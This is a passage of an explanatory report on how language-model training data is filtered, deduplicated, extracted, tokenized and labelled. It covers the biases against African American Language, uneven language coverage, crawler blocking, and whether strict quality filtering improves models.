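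Mohri and colleagues estimate that DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of the whole archive. One likely reason this figure is lower is that a small random sample contains fewer duplicates to remove.

A quality classifier is a small model that developers train to tell reference texts, which they consider good, from ordinary web pages. Like the model of restaurant reviews, it minimises its loss by reproducing the frequencies in its training data. With equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, the ideal score for a document $d$ is

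$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(d)}{p_{\text{ref}}(d) + p_{\text{web}}(d)}$$

where the two probabilities are the frequencies of such documents in the reference set and on the web. A style that makes up 3% of the reference set and 1% of the web scores 0.75. One that makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 1% of the web scores 0.09, however accurate or well written the documents are. The score measures resemblance, and the developers' choice of reference texts determines what the filter will keep.

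For Pile-CC, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, the reference set was pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Pile-CC's developers then set the threshold to get the amount of text they needed. Baack objects that Reddit's users are largely homogeneous and include toxic communities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Gururangan and colleagues as showing that developers' values can influence how they define quality.

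FineWeb-Edu selects text using a language model's ratings instead of a reference set. The model rated half a million snippets for educational value, and the developers trained a smaller model on those ratings to score hundreds of millions more.

### Removing duplicates

To find exact copies, a program calculates a hash from each document, a short number that serves as a fingerprint, and keeps one document for each hash. Changing one letter changes the hash, so near-copies need a different fingerprint. A common method is MinHash, which first breaks each document into a set of short overlapping word sequences. The similarity of two documents with sets $A$ and $B$ is the fraction of their sequences that they share:

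$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The program hashes every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Every sequence in either document is equally likely to have the smallest value overall, and the two documents have the same minimum only if the sequence with the smallest value occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore $J$.

Repeating this with, say, 112 different hash functions gives each document a fingerprint of 112 numbers. To avoid comparing every pair of documents in full, the program can split the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and look for documents that agree on at least one whole group. Two documents with similarity $J$ have a $1-(1-J^8)^{14}$ chance of agreeing on at least one group, which is 92% when $J$ is 0.8 and 5% when $J$ is 0.5.

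Deduplication also changes how much each text counts in training. A press release that a thousand websites have copied counts a thousand times before deduplication and about once after.

### Whose writing the filters remove

A filter can remove much of one variety of a language while keeping others. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, in 12 open training sets. The study used a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets, and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. The shares ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which the study included as a baseline because it keeps only educational text.

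Comparing the training set C4 with and without its block list shows the effect of a single filter. The filter removes every page that contains a word on a list of obscenities. It reduced the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million (8%), and the number with the AAL label from 447,032 to 280,604 (37%). Baack notes that the list also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They sampled equal numbers of AAL and White Mainstream English texts from RedPajama-v2, using only texts that the classifier had placed in one of the two groups with at least 80% probability. They put each filter's scores on a common scale and compared the two groups' averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. Two of the three exceptions included Wikipedia in their reference texts.

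This result is less certain because the classifier mislabelled many texts as AAL. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4. They found recognisable features of AAL in only 23% of the texts to which the classifier had given at least a 90% probability of being AAL. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or artists' names. Filters are supposed to remove such pages, so part of the difference in scores may reflect spam instead of dialect. The same errors inflate the counts of AAL in the training sets, although the classifier may also have missed some genuine examples.

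The texts that remain after filtering are often a poor guide to how people speak. The annotators thought 51% of the filtered C4 texts in which they found features of African American Language (AAL) were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and others were companies' social media posts imitating AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real AAL conversations above tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online.

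### The uneven supply of languages

An English filter removes text in other languages, but many of those languages are scarce in the crawl even before filtering. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.6% of websites in February 2026, followed by Spanish and German at 6.0% each.

Estimates of the share of websites in Chinese differ widely. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites a figure of 1.3% from W3Techs. *What languages does the web speak?*, by the data company Dataprovider, reports that its crawler found Chinese on roughly 10% of websites, second only to English. Rounding or a difference of a year or two can't explain so large a gap, so the two companies probably cover different sets of sites. Neither figure measures the amount of text. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat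 and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* counted 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because Keenable had speaker estimates for only seven of the languages, but the page shares come from Common Crawl's own statistics. Common Crawl's software can identify only 160 languages, so it cannot label pages in any others correctly.

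Volunteers have begun to suggest pages for the crawler to start from. Vaughan (2025) reports that 67 people had added more than 4,700 URLs in languages other than English. Each URL can lead the crawler to more pages, but these URLs are very few compared with the billions of pages in a single crawl.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Since 2023 many website owners have been withdrawing their pages from the sample. They do this mainly with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed it. In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites blocked Common Crawl. The share that blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, varied greatly by type of site:

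| Websites | Share blocking GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| News outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

The accuracy ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used the same ratings in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, so their study is only partly independent. Among sites with a robots.txt file, they found that 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked at least one AI crawler. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites did so. Popular sites block crawlers more often, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, since even the thousand most visited sites block GPTBot less than half as often as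 accurate news outlets do.

Between the first FineWeb release from 2020 and one from 2025, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. One would expect a drop if these sites were blocking crawlers, but the comparison does not separate the effect of blocking from other changes in the crawl.

More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from pages whose domains now block it. Yet the share of FineWeb that scores high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The blocks removed particular sources without lowering the average score. Common Crawl's archive still holds older copies of their pages, so its record of these sites stops at a certain date.

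In 2026 the choice of whether to allow AI training has partly moved from individual site owners to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search. Sites that earn money from advertising now disallow training by default, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. A default can remove a whole class of pages without each owner deciding to do so. Businesses with different interests still allow training crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 18 of 569 startup websites, or 3.2%, blocked any crawler that collects training data.

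Developers are also starting to get text by paying for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that Cloudflare planned to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI system's answer. Other publishers make deals with individual developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, which have licensing agreements, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. A developer that relies on Common Crawl cannot make up for this by giving those newspapers more weight, because new crawls no longer contain the pages the newspapers have blocked.

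## What is lost when documents and images are converted into training examples?

Developers cannot train a language model directly on a web page. The page is an HTML file, code that specifies what a browser displays and where, and it mixes the article with menus, advertisements and scripts. A program must first extract the content and write it as a single sequence of characters. Photographs and scanned documents need a similar conversion, usually into a caption or a label. Each conversion keeps some of the relations in the original and discards others, and a model cannot learn a relation that is missing from all its examples.

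### One table, three versions

Suppose a page contains this invented table of museum visitors, in thousands. Mill Road was closed in 2023, so one cell is empty.

| Museum | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour | 12 | 15 |
| Mill Road | | 9 |

A number in a table gets its meaning from its row and column. Plain text has no columns, so an extractor, the program that converts HTML into text, has to mark those positions in some other way or lose them. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared the extractors behind three well-known training sets.

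The extractor jusText, used for Nemotron-CC, looks for passages of ordinary sentences and generally deletes tables. Resiliparse, used for DCLM-Baseline, keeps the contents and puts spaces between them. In simplified form, the museum table becomes:

```
Museum 2023 2024
Harbour 12 15
Mill Road 9
```

The empty cell has vanished, so the 9 could belong to either year. Trafilatura, used for FineWeb, tries to write the table in Markdown, a simple markup that separates cells with vertical bars. This can preserve the empty cell, but trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of the others:

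```
| Museum    | 2023 | 2024 |
| Harbour   |      |      |
| Mill Road |      |      |
```

On a real web page listing a Pokémon's moves, the text extractor trafilatura dropped nearly all the table rows. Resiliparse, another extractor, kept them but ran some columns together, so a power of 80 became "08080".

### What the choice of extractor changes

Li and colleagues ran the same crawled pages through all three extractors and then applied DCLM-Baseline's filters and deduplication to each version. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. The filters score the extracted text, so a page can pass or fail depending on which extractor was used. In about 27% of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages.

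Combining the surviving pages from all three extractors recovers much of this text. It raised the yield by up to 71%, from 386 billion tokens to 662 billion. Part of that gain came from loosening the quality threshold for trafilatura and jusText. With equal thresholds, the increase was 46%. A second round of deduplication, to remove near-copies from different extractors, left a gain of up to 58%.

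The extra text did not lower a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on standard English benchmarks, which was 47.4 with resiliparse alone and 47.6 with the largest combination. Loosening the filter on resiliparse's output alone gave almost as many tokens, but lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 52.9 to 47.4. The model trained on the combination scored 50.8 on MMLU.

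General benchmarks barely distinguish the extractors from one another. In smaller models, their averages ranged from 28.5 to 29.6, and repeated runs with the same extractor varied by about as much. Questions about tables gave a very different result. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of 80% general web text and 20% pages with tables, changing only the extractor for the table pages:

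| Extractor for the table pages | Score on table questions |
| --- | --- |
| Resiliparse | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | 3.7 |
| jusText | 1.6 |
| No added table pages, twice the training | 1.1 |

All these scores are low, but adding resiliparse's version of the same pages to the last phase of training raised a stronger model's score from 5.0 to 22.4. Llama 3 8B, which performs similarly to that model on general benchmarks, scored 29.3.

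The effect on programming was smaller. A model trained with jusText's version of pages about code solved 21.4% of a set of programming problems. A model trained with resiliparse's version solved 25.0%, and one trained with ordinary web pages instead solved 22.5%. Removing the code from tutorials apparently made them less useful for training than ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

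### Extraction by a language model

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-written rules with a small language model that labels each block of a page as main content or not. The model only chooses among existing blocks, so it cannot invent text. Running it on 300 billion pages would cost too much, so the developers grouped pages built from the same template, ran the model on one page per group (0.4% of the total) and turned its decisions into rules for the rest.

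They tested the parser, MinerU-HTML, on 545 pages for which people had prepared correct versions. For code and formulas, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits needed to correct the output}}{\text{length of the longer version}}$$

and for tables it is a similar measure of rows and cells.

| Extractor | Code | Formulas | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
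| Trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Resiliparse has almost the lowest possible score for tables here, yet models trained on its output answered table questions best in the experiment by Li and colleagues. One possible reason is that the score measures whether rows and columns can be recovered, and resiliparse discards that structure, while a model may learn more from a full row of unmarked numbers than from a neat table with numbers missing. Li and colleagues could not rule out that other differences between the extractors explained the result, and they did not test MinerU-HTML.

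The new parser improved model performance only modestly. After identical filtering, a model trained on its output averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on trafilatura's. The lead was unsteady, since the two models had been tied two checkpoints earlier. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension but not programming, so they were a poor test of the parser's largest improvement.

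Even a perfect extractor depends on a definition of what counts as content. The annotators for *AICC* kept what people wrote, including comments and forum posts, and excluded usernames and timestamps. This makes the prose cleaner but removes the date and author from forum advice.

### How tokens divide numbers

A program called a tokenizer then cuts the extracted text into tokens. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a sample of text before the language model's training begins. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the program starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common strings therefore become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh", a typo that could get its own token if the sample came from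 the web but not if it came from edited books.

Tokenizers therefore differ in how much text a token covers, so the same $D$ in the scaling law can represent different amounts of text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, identical except for their tokenizers, on 100 billion tokens each. Those tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with one tokenizer and 471 with another.

Splitting a number into tokens can hide the place value of its digits. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7", while 13370 becomes "133" and "70". The same token stands for 1,330 in the first number and 13,300 in the second. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, gives each group a fixed place value. According to *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026), earlier work found that adding such commas improved integer arithmetic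 by up to 20%. Other developers avoid the problem by giving every digit its own token. The Qwen models do this, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

Tokens also determine what the model has to predict at each step. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the example 347 + 231 = 578. If 578 is one token, the model must choose among 1,000 possible answers at once, and the loss treats 579 as no closer than 112. If each digit is a token, the model makes three choices among ten. Random guessing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success either way, but with separate digits, training can reward the model for getting a single digit right.

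To find out whether reading or writing the tokens mattered more, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition, using whole numbers or separate digits for the question and the answer in every combination. The models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, whichever way they read the question. How the models read the question also affected at least their final accuracy. Among the best runs that wrote whole numbers, those that read digits got 98.9% of sums right, compared with 85.3% for those that read whole numbers. The digits were in reverse order, units first, which makes carrying easier, and the experiment did not cover models that write out intermediate steps. The result may not apply to large models, but it complicates comparisons between them. Only 11 of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning mentioned how the models they tested split numbers.

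### How tokens divide languages

A vocabulary learned mostly from English cuts other languages into smaller pieces. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences and their professional translations into the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every English token:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
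| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

GPT-4o's larger vocabulary greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for Hindi but not for Santali, which has its own script. The Indian company Sarvam built its tokenizer for these languages, and its results show that most of the extra tokens they need come from the vocabulary rather than the languages themselves. Users pay more for these extra tokens because companies charge by the token. They can also give a model less text, since it can read only a limited number of tokens at once. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, that limit holds about a fifth as much Odia as English.

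It is harder to establish whether the extra tokens also make a model worse. *The Token Tax* (2026) tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words took more tokens. But the languages whose words are split into the most tokens may also have the least training text, which would lower accuracy by itself.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, isolated the effect of the tokenizer by training models on the same mix of 31 languages with 54 tokenizers. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, which allows a fair comparison between tokenizers. Leaving a language out of the sample used to build the tokenizer raised the loss for that language in every case, and the choice of tokenizer generally mattered most for languages with little training text.

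Giving those languages a larger share of the tokenizer's sample made their results worse. In one test, Tamil received the largest share, and its loss rose by 0.27 bits per byte, the most of any language. The rise was about half as large when the model never saw the same document twice. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the additional tokens meant. Longer tokens save space, but each occurs less often, so a better vocabulary cannot make up for a lack of text.

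### What captions leave out

Models that connect images with language usually learn from pictures and the text that accompanies them. People write that text to tell a reader something, not to list what is visible. If one in 50 captions for photographs of six cats mentions the number of cats, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data will assign a 2% probability to a caption that mentions it, even when all six are clearly visible.

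In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They searched the captions for keywords and checked samples by hand to exclude false matches like "right of way". Only about 0.1% of captions described where one thing was in relation to another, 0.1% described something absent, 0.2% placed the scene before or after an event, and 1.7% gave a count, compared with 3.2% that contained the single word "black".

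Kamath and colleagues then tested models trained on these captions. When the models chose among four spatial descriptions of a picture, they were right 26% to 31% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When they had to choose the attribute that an object did not have, they scored only about 12%, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Across 32 models trained on up to two billion pairs, more data and larger models improved counting, barely improved negation and did not help with space or time. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either.

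Data collected more deliberately gave better results. Qwen2-VL, a model from 2024, got 98% of the spatial questions right but only 56% of the negation questions. All the models in the study are now old, so their scores are evidence about web captions, not about the abilities of current systems.

The most direct evidence that the writers' purpose causes the omissions comes from an experiment with 100 photographs. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same pictures under four sets of instructions, three of them adapted from existing data sets, and counted the captions that contained each kind of information:

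| Instructions | Count | Position | Before or after | Absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written for the study | 39 | 14 | 44 | 52 |
| PixMo | 43 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| COCO | 23 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

COCO's instructions told people not to describe the past or future. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions, and the new instructions asked for all four. People mostly supplied what the instructions requested and little else. In a small follow-up, raising the share of counting examples from 7% to 39% in a set of 26,000 training examples improved a model's counting score from 50.7 to 54.4, which was still far below human accuracy.

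No caption can include everything in an image. In an example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), annotators listed 24 things that could be mentioned about a photograph and selected five as its visual facts, among them a woman, a baby and a marker pen. The caption stated four of the five, so its coverage score was 0.8. The same caption could have received a different score if the annotators had selected different facts.

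### One label from several opinions

Class labels preserve even less detail than captions. Developers often ask several people to label an example and keep the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain joke offensive. With three annotators, the majority label is "offensive" 65% of the time, and with 101 it is "offensive" about 98% of the time. Hiring more annotators makes the label more consistent, but the data still leave out the answers of the 40% who disagree. If the developers trained a model on the individual answers instead, its loss would be lowest when it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.6.

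Research has increasingly challenged the assumption behind majority voting that disagreement consists of careless mistakes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people rated whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement persisted as more people gave ratings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some items that the majority had marked as safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups objected.

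A model trained on majority-vote labels may become too confident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found signs of this for social media posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. The study covered one data set and one family of models, and some of its two-to-one votes may have been split only because one person misread the post.

Keeping every answer would preserve the mistakes along with the real disagreements. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to separate the two. It keeps the differences when one group consistently answers differently, and removes answers that look like noise. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains a model to predict each group's answers. Both approaches outperformed training on majority labels, but they require the individual answers, so developers cannot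 use them on a data set that contains only the final labels.

Using language models as annotators does not avoid the problem. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that the models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with individual coders. Because the majority can overrule a reasonable minority interpretation, this does not necessarily mean the models were more accurate.

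### Wrong answers in well-known tests

Some labels are wrong, including many in the test sets that researchers use to measure progress. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a standard collection of scanned documents and found that about 10.5% of its labels were incorrect. A model that put every document in its true category would therefore score only about 89.5%, yet the best published result is 98.8%. Since that model's output differs from the given label on only 1.2% of documents, it must have reproduced at least about 89% of the wrong labels.

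A model can learn to predict wrong labels if they follow a pattern. About 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training data, and the near-copy of a mislabelled page may carry the same wrong label. The test score is then a fair estimate of how well the model predicts the collection's labels, but not of how well it recognises documents.

Tests made from cases that earlier models got wrong are especially likely to contain wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a data set are wrong, and a model's answers differ from 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. If researchers build a "hard" test from only the examples where the model and the label disagree, 32% of its labels will be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports an even higher share in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, where 41% of the sampled labels were wrong according to human checks. On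 the related ImageNet-A, AI judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a technique from educational testing to language-model benchmarks. The technique relates success on each question to the test-takers' ability. A question that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones, for example, may have a faulty answer key. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and reuse the labels for training, so an error can remain in the copies after someone corrects the original.

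## Does removing low-quality text make a better model?

Developers who strictly filter Common Crawl discard about 98% of its text. In 2024 experiments, training on the remaining text produced a much better model for a given amount of computing. In 2026, Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text produces the better model if the model is large enough and trains for long enough. The findings are compatible because the 2024 experiments limited the amount of computing, while the 2026 experiments limited the amount of text.

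### The case for filtering

Published models differ in size, design and training time as well as in data, so their scores are a poor guide to which training set is best. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, therefore fixed everything except the data. They ran 416 experiments at five scales. All models at a given scale had the same design and read the same number of tokens, and only the selection of text varied. The main score averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. These are some of the results for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens:

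| Selection after RefinedWeb's rules | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| The best-linked 20% of pages | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Pages that a simple word-based classifier scores highly | 30.2 |

Choosing the best-linked pages lowered the score, although Common Crawl uses a similar measure to choose domains. The word-based classifier gave the highest score, and the 10% of pages it rated highest became DCLM-Baseline. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on that set got 64% on MMLU, the test of academic subjects. Llama 3 8B got 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing to train. Filtering does not explain all of that difference in computing, since the developers also added code and mathematics to the training data. Leaked test questions probably don't explain it either, because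 removing the overlaps they could detect between the test and the training data did not lower the score.

Strict filtering had almost no downside in these experiments. At one scale, the pool held 7.85 trillion tokens and each model was trained on 138 billion. A filter that keeps 2% of that pool still leaves 157 billion tokens, so the model does not run out of new text.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained identical models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational. The educational text raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the MMLU score rose from 8 points above chance to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while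 a model trained on Matrix, the next best open data set on this test, needed 300 billion.

The strongest support since then comes from Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They trained more than 500 models to estimate how much computing it takes to reach a given score with each training set. Training on text selected by their best filter took about a fifth as much computing as training on unfiltered text, although the "unfiltered" text had already passed basic rules against spam and repetition. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in *TBDFILTERING*. Their filter improved the average score by 1% to 5% in relative terms for models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 172 billion tokens.

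### Which scores improve

Filtering improves scores mainly on a few tests. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on ten benchmarks. Adding DCLM's classifier raised the average from 63.3 to 64.8. Almost all of that increase came from MMLU and the two parts of ARC, and the gains and losses on the other seven benchmarks nearly cancelled out. Busa-Fekete and colleagues found a similar pattern for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which improved ARC scores by a relative 11% and changed scores on the other seven benchmarks by about 1% or less.

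Penedo and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted different kinds of text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the model trained on FineWeb was better on broad web text, Reddit posts and African American English tweets. The educational filter had shifted the training data towards one part of the target population and away from another.

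A strict quality filter can even make a model worse at predicting texts like the filter's own reference set, the examples its developers chose as good. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) filtered a large web collection with several reference sets and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, but the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the reference sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

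The reason is that a classifier ranks documents by how much more common they are in the reference set than on the web. Suppose a reference set consists of news reports and answers to questions, in these invented proportions:

| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News reports | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Answers to questions | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Everything else | 0% | 68% | 0 |

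Keeping the top 32% of the web preserves both the news and the answers, but tightening the filter to the top 2% leaves only the answers. A model trained on that 2% will predict news badly, even though news makes up most of the reference set. The model's score may still rise if the benchmark consists of questions.

To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The top-scoring texts were also the most similar to the benchmark questions. In another test, they used a filtered part of the web as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%. When they used the set to filter the web again, a model trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%, so the filter had selected text that was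 better for the benchmark than the reference set itself.

### How the benchmark gets into the filter

Developers usually choose the reference set by trying several and keeping the one with the best benchmark results. Li, Fang and colleagues compared four with models of 7 billion parameters:

| Reference texts | Score |
| --- | --- |
| AI assistant instructions and answers, and popular explanations from a Reddit forum | 41.0 |
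| A mix of Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages shared on Reddit | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, which uses no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so a classifier with unsuitable references may be no better than none. The references that led to the highest scores are mostly questions or instructions with answers, much like the tests. Because developers use test scores to decide which kind of text is good, they can end up favoring text that resembles the tests even if no test question leaks into the training data.

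Mizrahi and colleagues ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions. When they targeted ten common benchmarks, their model had the best average on those ten, 66.5, but scored 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for a model trained with DCLM's filter. When they targeted the 39 instead, their model scored 46.4 on them and still slightly outperformed the DCLM-filtered model on the original ten. Targeting a wide range of benchmarks therefore seems to produce broader ability, while optimising for a few familiar ones makes them a worse measure of that ability.

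Classifiers also respond to features that have little to do with content. In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, a classifier whose reference set contained mostly short documents learned to score short web pages higher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The rewriting raised about 6% or 7% of the pages above the threshold for FineWeb-Edu. Some of the rewritten pages may be easier for a model to learn from, but the study did not train one to find out.

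### What happens when the text runs out

Mohri and colleagues changed the question from which text is best for a fixed computing budget to how good a model can become with a fixed supply of text. For a data set $D$, they looked for the lowest loss across all model sizes $M$ and training lengths $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\ \text{loss}(D, M, N)$$

They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many epochs. They averaged each model's loss over three collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of AI-written educational texts. Developers had filtered or generated all three for training, so any bias in the test would favour filtering.

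On the smallest pool, the researchers compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better with the unfiltered text than with any of the four looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same trend.

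The strictest filter, DCLM's, left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest pool, which might have made the comparison unfair. The researchers repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, and the unfiltered pool still did better.

Larger pools needed much more training before the unfiltered text overtook the text that passed RefinedWeb's rules. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the crossing points were roughly:

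| Size of unfiltered pool | Epochs needed | Tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

A pool 15 times larger required about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million parameters overtook on the smallest pool but showed no sign of doing so on the largest. Enough training is therefore not sufficient unless the model is also large enough for the pool.

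### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues then added deliberately bad text to the smallest pool. One kind was random sequences of 10,000 made-up words, each three to eight letters long, which contain no information about language. This text made small models worse, but it did less harm as the models grew. Adding a small amount, 20% of the pool, improved the results slightly. The researchers suggest that it may have discouraged memorisation, or that its word lengths and spaces resembled real text enough to help.

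The other kind consisted of new web pages with their words in random order. These hurt small models more, presumably because shuffled text is harder to distinguish from normal text. But for a 330-million-parameter model, nearly every mixture with shuffled pages beat the original pool after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception was the mixture with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, though its loss was still falling.

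Shuffled pages can help because they keep some information. When the words of "The capital of France is Paris" are shuffled, "France" and "Paris" still occur together. The result is evidence that large models can use very poor text, but the shuffled pages also added new material, so it does not show that shuffling a page the model already has would help.

The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document. No earlier text shows whether the words will be in order or shuffled, so the model's prediction has to allow for both. After some of the text, the model can usually distinguish the two cases. From then on, the shuffled pages cause only a covariate shift, which does little harm to a model large enough to treat them separately.

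### Why size might matter

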